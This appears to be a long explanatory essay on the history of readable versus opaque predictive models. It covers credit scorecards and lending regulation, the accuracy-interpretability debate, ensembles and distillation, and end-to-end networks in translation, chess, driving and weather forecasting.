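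The company Fair, Isaac sold its first scorecard in 1958, before the law existed, because a scorecard was quicker and more consistent than a loan officer's judgment. The law later gave lenders a reason to keep using scorecards, since applicants can sue over violations. Punitive damages can reach $10,000 for an individual and, in a class action, $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less.

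### What regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

Lenders must still give reasons, but federal regulators have withdrawn much of their guidance on how to do so. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, warned in a circular that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. A 2023 circular warned them against ticking a standard reason on the sample form when the real one was different. In May 2025 the agency withdrew 67 guidance documents, including the 2022 circular (PYMNTS, *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*) and the 2023 one (Forvis Mazars, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements*, 2025).

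The CFPB called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*. The circulars only interpreted a duty that comes from the act and the regulation, so lenders remain bound by it. Consumer lawyers may still cite the withdrawn documents in court, and the National Consumer Law Center has published advice on how to do so (NCLC, 2025).

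The agency then amended Regulation B itself in April 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, in force since 21 July, and none concerns the reasons for a refusal. The most important removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because it fell harder on a protected group, even if the lender did not intend that. To pass that test, lenders had to study what their models were doing, so removing it takes away a separate incentive to understand them.

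In 2011 two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance on *model risk*, the danger of losses from wrong or misused models. It called for independent experts to examine whether a model's design made sense and whether its predictions came true. Banks could still use opaque models, but these were harder to approve because reviewers had less to examine.

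On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced it with looser guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the new guidance, although they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of the law. When reviewers cannot practically assess a model's theory, the guidance suggests using interpretability measures or comparing the model with others. The OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026).

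Parts of the new guidance still favour readable methods. It treats complexity as a source of risk, and its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules without a statistical basis, so a bank that uses plain rules avoids this kind of review. The guidance does not cover generative AI. The agencies promised to ask for public comment on banks' use of it but had not yet done so in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

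### Explanations computed afterwards

Some lenders now use machine learning to decide on applications and calculate the reasons afterwards. In *Supervisory Highlights: Advanced Technologies* (January 2025), the CFPB described credit-scoring models, some with more than a thousand input variables. Its examiners told lenders to test whether their methods for choosing the reasons produced accurate results. The online lending company Upstart bases its business on such models. It is harder to establish how common they are across the industry, partly because many lenders use machine learning to find useful variables, which they then put into an ordinary scorecard.

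A common way to extract reasons uses *Shapley values*. The software replaces the refused applicant's facts with those of a reference applicant, one at a time and in every possible order, and averages each fact's effect on the score.

The main reason for refusing a loan can change with the approved applicant used as the reference, even when the network and the refused applicant stay the same. The three-unit loan network in the first section gave a score of −1.50 to an applicant with two missed payments and three years in the job. An approved applicant with no missed payments and five years in the job scores 6.50. If that applicant is the reference, missed payments account for 6.0 of the 8.0-point difference and time in the job for 2.0. If the reference is instead an approved applicant with one missed payment and ten years in the job, who scores 4.70, time in the job accounts for 3.3 of the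 6.2-point difference and missed payments for 2.9.

A scorecard's reasons also depend on the comparison group, but anyone with the card can redo the subtraction. When a model has a thousand interacting variables, software has to use shortcuts to estimate the averages, and different shortcuts can give different answers. The research organisation FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford University tested explanation tools from seven companies for *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022). Some tools reliably identified the variables behind a model's decisions, but none was best for every purpose. A lender can therefore use an opaque model and still satisfy the law, provided it pays for an explanation tool and checks the tool's output.

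### Does accuracy require opacity?

Leo Breiman, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, did much to make the case for accepting opaque models. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) he compared single decision trees, which a person can follow from question to question, with his own random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. The forest had an error rate of 3.4% in recognising printed letters, compared with 12.4% for the single tree. The gap was small in predicting diabetes, where the forest's error rate was 24.2% and the tree's was 25.3%. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

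Breiman also doubted that readable models explain as much as they appear to. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a simple equation, and many of the resulting equations may fit the data almost equally well while suggesting quite different causes. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. A researcher who picks one equation and treats it as the truth about nature may be badly misled, so Breiman preferred to find the most accurate model and then extract information from it.

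The statistician David Cox replied in the same journal issue that people often need predictions for conditions different from those under which they collected the data. Breiman had tested accuracy on held-back cases from the same source as the training data. Such a test could not have exposed the asthma problem in the pneumonia project, because the test patients had received the same intensive care as the training patients.

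In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for tables of meaningful facts, such as age, income or number of arrests. She wrote that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on such data once the analyst has prepared the variables properly.

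One of Rudin's examples was COMPAS, a commercial tool that some US courts use in criminal cases. It can draw on more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is secret. Rudin's group found a short list of rules that predicted rearrest within two years about as accurately as COMPAS. The list predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. In a 2018 contest run by FICO (formerly Fair, Isaac), entrants were supposed to build an opaque model of home-equity loans and explain it. Rudin's team found that opaque models were no more accurate than a readable one, and submitted the readable one instead.

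She also objected to after-the-fact explanations in principle. If an explanation always agreed with the model, the lender or court could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that sometimes disagrees with the model is wrong in those cases, and the person relying on it cannot tell which cases those are.

Breiman took the Rashomon effect, in which many models are about equally accurate, as a reason to distrust the explanation drawn from any one of them, while Rudin saw a good chance that at least one is readable. Her argument seems stronger for someone choosing a model to make decisions with, who needs to know what that model does more than whether others could have done the job. But it does not answer Breiman's warning to scientists, who want to know what causes the outcome.

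Noise helps to explain Rudin's results. Whether a person is arrested again or repays a loan depends on many things that are not in the data, so every method soon reaches a similar limit on accuracy. Semenova, Chen and colleagues, including Rudin, developed this argument in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023). The argument suggests that her findings should hold in lending and criminal justice, but gives no reason to expect the same for tasks like recognising letters, where the input is nearly always enough to determine the right answer.

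Other critics question how much readability is worth. The philosopher Alex London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors have long used drugs such as aspirin without knowing how they worked, because trials had shown that they worked. On this view, hospitals should insist on careful testing for the intended use and not give up accuracy for an explanation. The argument is weaker where nobody runs the trial. Cooper and colleagues pointed out that it would be unethical to send randomly chosen pneumonia patients home. Without such an experiment, inspecting the model is one of the few ways to catch an error like the asthma rule.

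Later comparisons mostly support Rudin on tabular data. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues tested seven kinds of additive model and seven other common methods on twenty datasets in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), and found no strict trade-off. But opaque methods are still improving. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), Hollmann and colleagues reported that their pre-trained neural network, TabPFN, outperformed earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows, and did so in a few seconds when the other methods had been tuned for hours. If that advantage holds in practice, the pressure on readable models will come as much from how quickly the alternative can be built as from its accuracy.

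The two sides agree on several points. A single small tree usually predicts less well than a forest. For photographs, sound and raw text, neural networks perform far better than any short list of rules, and Rudin's own work on images adds readable parts to a neural network rather than replacing it. Both sides also accept that readability can take work, and Rudin acknowledges that a good interpretable model may need more computing and more expert time to build than an opaque one. The developer pays for this, and may also earn more from a secret formula that customers cannot copy.

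### What the surviving models had in common

From the early 1990s, many of the banks that used scorecards for lending also adopted Falcon, a neural-network system that flags suspicious card payments. Fair, Isaac bought its maker in 2002. Regulation B requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, but it generally does not count a declined card payment as such a refusal. Banks could therefore use neural networks to detect fraud without having to explain each declined payment, while they kept scorecards for lending. The law is probably not the whole explanation, since fraud patterns also change faster and involve more data, which favours methods that learn complicated patterns.

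Medicine is split in a similar way. Risk scores built from a few recorded facts have stayed readable, while neural networks have spread in the analysis of scans, where no readable method performs nearly as well. US law gives software makers some incentive to keep their programs readable. Since 2016, certain programs that advise doctors have been exempt from regulation as medical devices if the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images.

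The readable models that lasted worked on tables of named facts, where they gave up little accuracy, and somebody with power over their use had a reason to want an explanation. In lending, a legislature wanted explanations, backed by applicants who could sue. In the pneumonia project, the researchers wanted them because they would have had to answer for harm to patients. A duty to give reasons could in principle extend to language models, but dropping written reasoning can save money on computing, while dropping scorecards and risk scores could not, because they take only a handful of additions to run.

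## Ensembles compressed into single models, 2006 to 2015

An *ensemble* combines the predictions of several models into one. By the early 2000s, ensembles were often the most accurate models available, but they took much more computing to run than scorecards because every member had to process every case. Ten similar networks need about ten times the computing and storage of one.

Combining models helps because their mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose three models each classify 80% of cases correctly and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote is right whenever at least two of them are, which happens in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of cases. If all three made the same mistakes, the vote would be right only 80% of the time. Real ensembles fall in between, because their members usually learn from the same data.

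### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 the film-rental company Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. It released about 100 million ratings, on a scale of one to five stars, from 480,189 customers. Netflix scored entries by root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Cinematch scored 0.9525, so a winner needed 0.8572 or less.

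BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of three teams, won in 2009 with 0.8567, an improvement of 10.06%. Its final entry was a weighted sum of about 820 sets of predictions (Töscher, Jahrer and Bell, 2009, *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*). Many of these overlapped. On the ratings behind the public leaderboard, 18 sets were enough for an improvement of more than 10%, though 11 of them were blends of other predictions.

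Most of the improvement came from a few good algorithms. *Big & Personal*, by Xavier Amatriain of Netflix, gives figures for the entry that won an interim prize in 2007. The entry's best single algorithm had an error of 0.8914, about 6% better than Cinematch, and a blend of its two best was about 7.5% better. Blending all 107 algorithms raised the improvement to 8.43%, so the other 105 added less than one percentage point. Single algorithms also improved during the contest. *Combining Predictions for an accurate Recommender* lists an error of about 0.88 for the best one and less than 0.87 for a blend.

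Netflix deployed the two best algorithms from 2007 after adapting them to handle more than 5 billion ratings, but it never deployed the full winning blend. Amatriain writes that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort", and that the company's interest had by then moved beyond predicting ratings. Engineering effort here means the work of building and maintaining the system. He doesn't cite the computing needed for each prediction or the blend's opacity as reasons.

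The blend was already opaque in 2007, when it had 107 parts. A blog post from that year, *bellkor ensemble for recommendations*, called the approach "difficult to explain, hard to understand why it works". Later, Töscher and colleagues trained each new model until the blend stopped improving, even if the model's own accuracy had already peaked. This improved the blend but made the individual models less accurate and less meaningful on their own.

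### Model compression

In *Model Compression* (2006), Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil addressed the computing resources needed to run large ensembles. Caruana had earlier worked on the pneumonia project. The three researchers wanted the accuracy of a large ensemble on devices where it would not fit, such as hearing aids and hand-held computers. Their method has four steps.

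1. Train a large ensemble on the labelled data.
2. Gather a much larger set of cases without labels, or invent them.
3. Run every case through the ensemble and record its score.
4. Train a small neural network to reproduce those scores.

Step 2 was the difficult one, because many applications have no large stock of unlabelled cases. The researchers wrote a procedure called MUNGE, which finds the case most similar to a real one and randomly swaps some of their values. For example, two similar loan applicants might swap their years in the current job but keep their own numbers of missed payments. Nobody needs to know whether the invented applicants would have repaid, because the small network only has to learn what the ensemble would predict for them.

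The researchers tested the method on eight tasks, each with two possible answers. According to *Model Compression for Dynamic Forecast Combination* (2021), the small network performed about as well as the ensemble and was "1000 times smaller and 1000 times faster". It also clearly beat the best single model in the ensemble.

It is odd that a small network can learn from an ensemble what it could not learn from the original data. Ba and Caruana, in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, studied this with a standard collection of recorded speech. A network with a single layer of 8,000 units misidentified 23.1% of speech sounds when they trained it on the original labels. A similar network of about the same size, trained on the averaged scores of nine deeper networks, got 21.6% wrong. (The nine networks together got 18.5% wrong, so the copy was far from perfect.)

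Ba and Caruana suggest that an ensemble can reduce the effect of wrong labels, and that its graded scores are easier to learn from than just the correct answer. They conclude that the small network could represent the better solution, but that existing training methods could not find it from the labels alone. Developers therefore needed the large model to train the small one, but could often do without it afterwards.

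### Distillation

Three Google researchers, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), developed the idea further in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and named it *distillation*. They trained a small model, now usually called the student, on the probabilities that a larger model or ensemble, the teacher, assigned to every possible answer.

A network that chooses among several answers first computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each one. A formula called the *softmax* then turns the logits *z* into probabilities *q*:

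*q*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the *temperature*, normally 1. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities. Suppose a teacher model is given an image of a handwritten 2 and outputs probabilities for only three digits.

| Digit | Logit | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

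The correct label records only that the image is a 2. The teacher's probabilities, which Hinton and colleagues call *soft targets*, also show that this particular 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7. At *T* = 1, the probabilities of the wrong digits can be as low as one in a million or one in a billion, so they barely affect the student's training. At *T* = 4, they affect it much more.

The student trains on the soft targets and, where they are available, the correct labels. The quantity it minimises is a weighted combination of two penalties:

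loss = *T*² × *H*(teacher at *T*, student at *T*) + *w* × *H*(correct label, student at 1)

*H* is the cross-entropy, −Σ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ, where *p* is the target probability and *q* is the student's. It is lowest when the two match. Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results when the correct labels had considerably less weight than the soft targets. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

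The factor *T*² keeps the soft targets from losing influence as the temperature rises. Without it, the first penalty pushes each of the student's logits by an amount proportional to (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) / *T*. Raising *T* shrinks this push in two ways: it increases the divisor and brings the two sets of probabilities closer together. At high temperatures, the push is roughly proportional to 1/*T*².

Suppose the student's logits for the same image are 4, 4 and 2. The soft targets' push on the first logit is 0.046 at *T* = 4 and only 0.011 at *T* = 8. The correct label's push on that logit, before weighting, is 0.53 at both temperatures, so it would far outweigh the soft targets' push. Multiplying the soft targets' push by *T*² raises it to 0.74 and 0.72, so a developer can try different temperatures without upsetting the balance between the two penalties.

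At a high enough temperature, distillation amounts to matching the student's logits to the teacher's, which is how Caruana and his collaborators had trained their small networks.

Hinton and colleagues first tried distillation on a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors. A smaller one made 146 when trained normally, but 74 when it also learned from the large network's soft targets. In another run, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected a single constant that made the network answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network assigned to images of other digits.

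For a commercial test on speech recognition, the researchers trained ten copies of a slightly outdated version of the network behind Android voice search. Each copy had about 85 million weights and started from a different random point, and the training data was 2,000 hours of speech. The researchers then distilled the ten into one network of the original size. The results measure frame accuracy, which is the share of short slices of sound that the system classified correctly.

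| System | Frame accuracy | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 58.9% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 61.1% | 10.7% |
| Distilled network | 60.8% | 10.7% |

The distilled network kept 1.9 of the 2.2 points that the ensemble had gained in frame accuracy, and all of its small reduction in word errors. Running it took about a tenth of the ensemble's computation, the same as the original single network. Training it took far more computation than training a single network directly, since Google had to train the ensemble's ten networks first. A company with many users can spread that extra computation over a very large number of queries. But Google's main image-recognition network had already taken about six months to train, so Hinton and colleagues ruled out training a full ensemble of them and added smaller specialist networks instead.

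### What disappeared with the ensemble

Compression and distillation mostly replaced one opaque model with another. Breiman had given his own random forests an F for interpretability, and nobody could follow 820 blended predictions either. But a person who doesn't understand an ensemble's members can still use the amount of disagreement among them.

Suppose ten networks estimate the chance that an X-ray shows a fracture. For one patient, all ten give 50%. For another, five give 95% and five give 5%. The average is 50% both times, but the first X-ray is probably ambiguous, while the second may be unlike anything in the training data. A hospital might send the second X-ray to a specialist. A single student network trained only on the averages would give 50% for both, so the hospital couldn't see from its output that the ten networks had disagreed about the second.

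*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) identifies this loss and proposes to remedy it by training the student to reproduce the whole spread of the members' predictions. On several image datasets, the resulting model came close to the ensemble's accuracy and detected its own errors and unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary distilled model. *Hydra* (2020) proposes a student with one shared body and a separate output for each member of the original ensemble. Developers could therefore have kept much of the signal with a modest amount of extra computation.

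Researchers dispute how useful disagreement among an ensemble's members is for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested it on a large and varied collection of photographs. On some sets of unfamiliar images, disagreement scored 30–40% worse than the uncertainty in a single network's own probabilities on a standard measure of false positives. Ensembles still did better than single networks when they averaged their members' individual warning scores.

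Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that a single larger network could match an ensemble's accuracy and uncertainty estimates. If so, a company could replace an ensemble with a good single model without losing much, although this may not apply to distilled students, which are usually small.

Engineers still use disagreement among an ensemble's members as a warning that a prediction may be wrong. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) examines this for networks that stand in for slow engineering simulations. Members that have learned nearly the same thing will agree closely even when they are all wrong, so agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Running the members in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation, which limits engineers to small ensembles that give less stable estimates.

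### Distilling networks into decision trees

Distillation can also turn an opaque model into a more readable one. Craven and Shavlik did this in the mid-1990s, a decade before model compression, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their program, TREPAN, builds a decision tree by running cases through a trained network and recording its outputs.

An ordinary tree-building program runs short of data further down the tree, because each question splits the remaining cases into smaller groups. TREPAN could generate as many extra cases as it needed and have the network label them. It considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question. Some questions had the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?", so one question could replace several simpler ones. Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 questions so that people could read them.

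Frosst and Hinton (2017) used soft targets for the same purpose in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*. Each question in their trees combines all the input values into a probability of going right instead of left. The table gives the percentage of test cases each model classified correctly in the two studies.

| Task | Network | Tree distilled from network | Tree trained on data alone |
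|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 81.8 | 71.0 |
| Promoters (DNA sites where gene copying starts) | 90.6 | 87.6 | 84.4 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 91.4 | 90.3 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2 | 90.8 | 89.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 99.2 | 96.8 | 94.5 |
| Printed letters | 95.9 (ensemble) | 81.0 | 78.0 |

The distilled trees were more accurate than ordinary ones on every task, and some were also much smaller. For protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 questions, while a standard program's averaged 155. But the distilled trees were always less accurate than the networks, by three percentage points or less on Craven and Shavlik's four tasks and by about 15 on printed letters. On handwritten digits, the tree made about four times as many errors as the network, though the difference looks small in the table.

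Frosst and Hinton's trees were also harder to read than ordinary ones. Explaining how the tree classified a digit means inspecting up to eight questions, each of which weights every pixel. Some make sense when displayed as pictures, such as one that separates 3s from 8s by checking for ink in the two places where a 3 is open and an 8 is closed.

A distilled tree can replace the network or explain it, and Rudin's objection to after-the-fact explanations applies to the second use. TREPAN's trees agreed with the networks on 86% to 96% of test cases. At 86% agreement, a tree used as an explanation would be wrong about one decision in seven. If the tree replaced the network, it would give a true account of every decision, but accuracy would fall by three percentage points.

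TREPAN extracts a tree using only the network's answers. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) describes a method that also uses the network's internal numbers, and proves that this can make extracting a tree much faster. The proof assumes that the network already represents the tree's branches internally in a simple form, which not every network does.

Frosst and Hinton point out that their tree will often run much faster than the network it came from. Speed therefore favoured the more readable model here, and developers who kept the network did so for its accuracy.

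### Distillation in commercial use

By 2025 distillation was a standard way to make smaller language models. Google trained its Gemma 3 models partly on a larger model's probabilities for each next token, much as Hinton and colleagues had done for speech. The Chinese company DeepSeek instead trained six smaller models on text, using about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1, so they learned to write out their reasoning as well as give answers. Developers can also use distillation to train a model to skip the written reasoning.

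Competitors can try to distill a model using only the text it produces, without access to its weights. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models. Companies also withhold raw chains of thought, partly to prevent this copying, so distillation has made some readable reasoning harder for outsiders to see.

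## Hand-built stages replaced by single trained networks, 2012 to 2026

In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had trained it on 1.2 million labelled images. With five guesses per photograph, it missed the right category 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Like most vision programs of the time, the runner-up computed features that researchers had designed by hand, such as the directions of edges, and passed them to a trained classifier. The winner learned its own features from the pixels. By 2015 the best error rate was below 4%, and hand-designed features had nearly disappeared from the contest.

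### What an engineer can inspect in a pipeline

A *pipeline* is a chain of separately built stages, each passing a defined result to the next. In a self-driving car, a vision stage might turn camera images into a list of nearby objects, a second stage might predict where each object will go, and a third might choose a path. If the car brakes hard on an empty road, an engineer can check the list in the log. If it contains a pedestrian who was not there, the fault lies in the vision stage, and if it is correct, the engineer checks the later stages.

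An *end-to-end* network takes in the images and produces the path directly. Training adjusts all its weights together to reduce the error in the final output, so the numbers passed between its layers can take any form that helps. Those numbers have no agreed meaning, and the engineer has no list of intermediate results to inspect.

The list also omits information that later stages cannot recover. For example, the entry "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead" leaves out that the person is looking at a phone. Merging the stages can therefore improve accuracy even if it saves no money.

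### Google Translate

Until 2016 Google Translate relied on phrase tables, which developed from IBM's statistical translation. A *phrase table* lists short runs of words in one language with their possible translations and a probability for each. Other components handled word order and favoured fluent output. An engineer who found a common phrase mistranslated could look up its entry and change it, but it was still as hard as it had been at IBM to follow why the system ranked one whole sentence above another.

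*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) described the replacement, a network with eight layers that read the source sentence and eight that write the translation. Its nearest equivalent to a phrase table is a set of *attention* weights, which set how much each source word contributes to the next piece of output. An engineer can print these weights, but the paper warns that the word-to-word alignments they give are unstable in deep networks. Neural systems also sometimes left out part of a sentence, so the team added a penalty for translations that gave some source words too little attention.

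Google based its headline result of 60% fewer translation errors on quality ratings, not a count of errors. Bilingual raters scored translations of 500 sentences per language pair from 0 to 6. From English to Spanish, the old system averaged 4.885, the network 5.428 and human translators 5.504. The network closed 0.543 of the 0.619-point gap between the old system and human translators, which Google reported as an 87% improvement. Improvements for the other five language pairs ranged from 58% to 83%. The gain was large for a single change, although the test used isolated sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, which are easier to translate than whole documents.

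Google's neural network translated better than its phrase-based system but cost more to run per sentence. The Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip Google had designed for neural networks, kept the increase tolerable. Wu and colleagues described neural translation as generally much slower than phrase-based translation, and sometimes prohibitively expensive. Translating 6,003 test sentences took 1,322 seconds on a machine with two ordinary processors and 384 seconds when the machine also had a TPU. To suit the chip, the team rounded most of the network's numbers to 8 or 16 bits, with no measurable loss of quality.

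Jeff Dean, one of the paper's co-authors, later said that about 500 lines of code had replaced about 500,000. The comparison overstates how much simpler the system became to build, because the 500 lines call on a very large software library, and training one basic English–French model took six days on 96 graphics processors.

### Stockfish

A chess engine looks ahead through possible moves, scores the positions it reaches, and chooses the move that leads to the best score it can force. Until 2020, the free engine Stockfish computed these scores with a hand-written formula. Cafiero (2026) prints part of the formula in *Chess*. It adds up terms for many features, including the value of the pieces, their mobility, threats, advanced pawns and king safety. From 2017, an interactive guide described on the Chessprogramming wiki let anyone enter a position and see the score term by term, so a club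 player could find out that a position scored badly mainly because of an exposed king.

In August 2020 the developers of the chess program Stockfish added a small neural network called NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network", which was invented for shogi (Japanese chess). Its inputs record which piece stands on which square. When a knight moves from f3 to e5, the program subtracts the weights for a knight on f3 from the first layer's running totals and adds those for a knight on e5, instead of recomputing the whole layer. This makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor.

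The neural network was still slower than the old formula. The chess site Lichess found that Stockfish could search 4 million positions with the formula in the time it took to search 2.25 million with the network. But the network judged positions so much better that the engine played more strongly in the same amount of time. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a 60,000-game test in which the neural version gained 93 Elo rating points, equivalent to winning about 63% of the available game points. A smaller test could easily have missed this gain. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* describes a 600-game tournament in which the old version, the neural version and the rival engine Leela Chess Zero finished almost level.

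The developers had trained the network on scores from Stockfish's own searches, which at that time used the hand-written formula, so the network learned from the evaluation it later replaced, as in distillation. It could improve on that formula because each training score came from searching several moves ahead, and the network was trained to predict that score from the position alone.

For three years Stockfish contained both the neural network and the older, readable formula for evaluating positions. The developers had adopted the network because it was more accurate, and in July 2023 they removed the formula to reduce maintenance. By then it scored only positions where one side was so far ahead that speed mattered more than precision. The explanation that accompanied the change, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, calls the formula "probably the best of its class"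 but no longer worth maintaining. The formula made up about a quarter of the program's code, and removing it weakened the program by roughly 2 Elo points.

Some users objected, including the developer of a Stockfish variant, who complained in the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023) that the project did not care about giving human players a tool to improve with. The project's developers judged changes by whether they won games, and tournaments give no credit for explanations. But Stockfish is free software, so the variant's developer could keep the classical formula in his own version.

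The formula's terms proved useful for studying other networks. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) tested whether the internal numbers of AlphaZero, DeepMind's neural chess program, could be used to predict the named scores from an earlier version of Stockfish, such as king safety and mobility. Many of the scores could be predicted this way. Human ideas have also returned to Stockfish itself as inputs. Version 18, released in 2026, gives the network information about which pieces are under threat, and its developers credit this with more accurate evaluations. The search around the network is still ordinary code that a programmer can read.

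### Driving software

By the late 2010s most driving programs already used neural networks to recognise objects, but engineers still wrote much of the planning code by hand. Version 12 of Tesla's driver-assistance software reached customers in early 2024. According to its release notes, a single end-to-end network, trained on millions of video clips, replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for driving on city streets.

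In August 2023 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, broadcast a test drive in which the car started to go through a red light and he had to brake. He said the fix was to train the network on more video of such junctions. With hand-written planning code, an engineer could have searched for the faulty condition and checked that the correction worked.

In October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's work on AI, defended the choice of a single network. He argued that programmers struggle to write rules for judgements such as whether to drive through a deep puddle or swerve briefly into an empty oncoming lane. He also said that separating perception from planning loses information, and that a single network takes a predictable time to reach each decision. Engineers can still inspect some of what the network computes, he added, because it can produce readable outputs such as a three-dimensional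 map of occupied space. These arguments mainly concern quality and ease of development. There is little public evidence on how much the change itself improved safety, since Tesla was also adding training data.

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, kept separate stages so that it could check the car's decisions against explicit rules. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, all of Mobileye, set these out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). One rule gives the minimum safe distance *d* behind another car:

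*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

Here *v* is the speed of the following car and *u* the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes a worst case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can (*B*), while the following car keeps accelerating (at *a*) for its whole response time (ρ) and then brakes only moderately (*b*). If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with a response time of half a second, acceleration of 2 and braking rates of 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres. A regulator can dispute any of these numbers. But the software can apply the rule only if an earlier stage supplies the other car's distance and speed.

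In December 2025 Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, described a system whose parts are trained together and exchange internal numbers, but which also produces explicit descriptions of objects and roads. A separate layer in the car checks each planned path before the car follows it.

Research systems show how pressure to reduce computation can undo such a compromise. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu et al., 2023) trained a chain of stages as one network but kept a readable output, such as a map or a predicted path, at each stage. *PARA-Drive* (Weng et al., 2024) put the planner alongside those stages instead of after them. Developers can use the readable outputs during training and switch them off in the car, which makes the system nearly three times as fast. The planner does not depend on these outputs even when they stay on, so Rudin's objection to after-the-fact explanations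 applies to them too. A correct map on the engineer's screen does not prove that the planner took the same road layout into account.

### Weather forecasting

A physics-based forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes and applies equations for motion, heat and moisture to each one in short time steps. It starts from an estimate of the current weather everywhere, which forecasting centres produce through *data assimilation*, combining recent observations with a short earlier forecast. The result, called an analysis, is a complete map of the atmosphere that a meteorologist can inspect. The simulation uses rough approximations for some processes, such as cloud formation. Even specialists cannot follow its every step, but they can trace an error to a particular process and test a change to it.

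The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put AIFS, a neural network, into daily use in February 2025. AIFS starts from an estimate of the current weather, predicts the weather six hours later, and repeats the step from its own prediction. Meteorologists can still inspect the map for each step, but they can't see a physical reason for the change from one map to the next. In July 2025 the centre added a version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible outcomes. According to ECMWF (2025), this version is over ten times faster than the physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

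Part of that saving comes from a coarser grid. AIFS runs at a resolution of 31 kilometres. The physics-based system runs at 9, so it needs about twelve times as many points to cover the same area, and shorter time steps. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reports savings of a similar size. A 16-day forecast from its AI model takes about 40 minutes and 0.3% of the computing power its physics model needs, according to Carrier Management (2026), and NOAA's head cited lower cost as a benefit. Such figures leave out the energy used for training, as TechSpot points out. A centre trains a model occasionally but runs it several times a day, so training reduces the saving but probably does not cancel it.

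Unlike Google's translation network, the weather networks were cheaper to run and usually more accurate. ECMWF reported gains of up to 20% on many measures, including temperature and the tracks of tropical cyclones. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, September 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's model had predicted the paths of that year's hurricanes better than any other publicly available model, and better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts.

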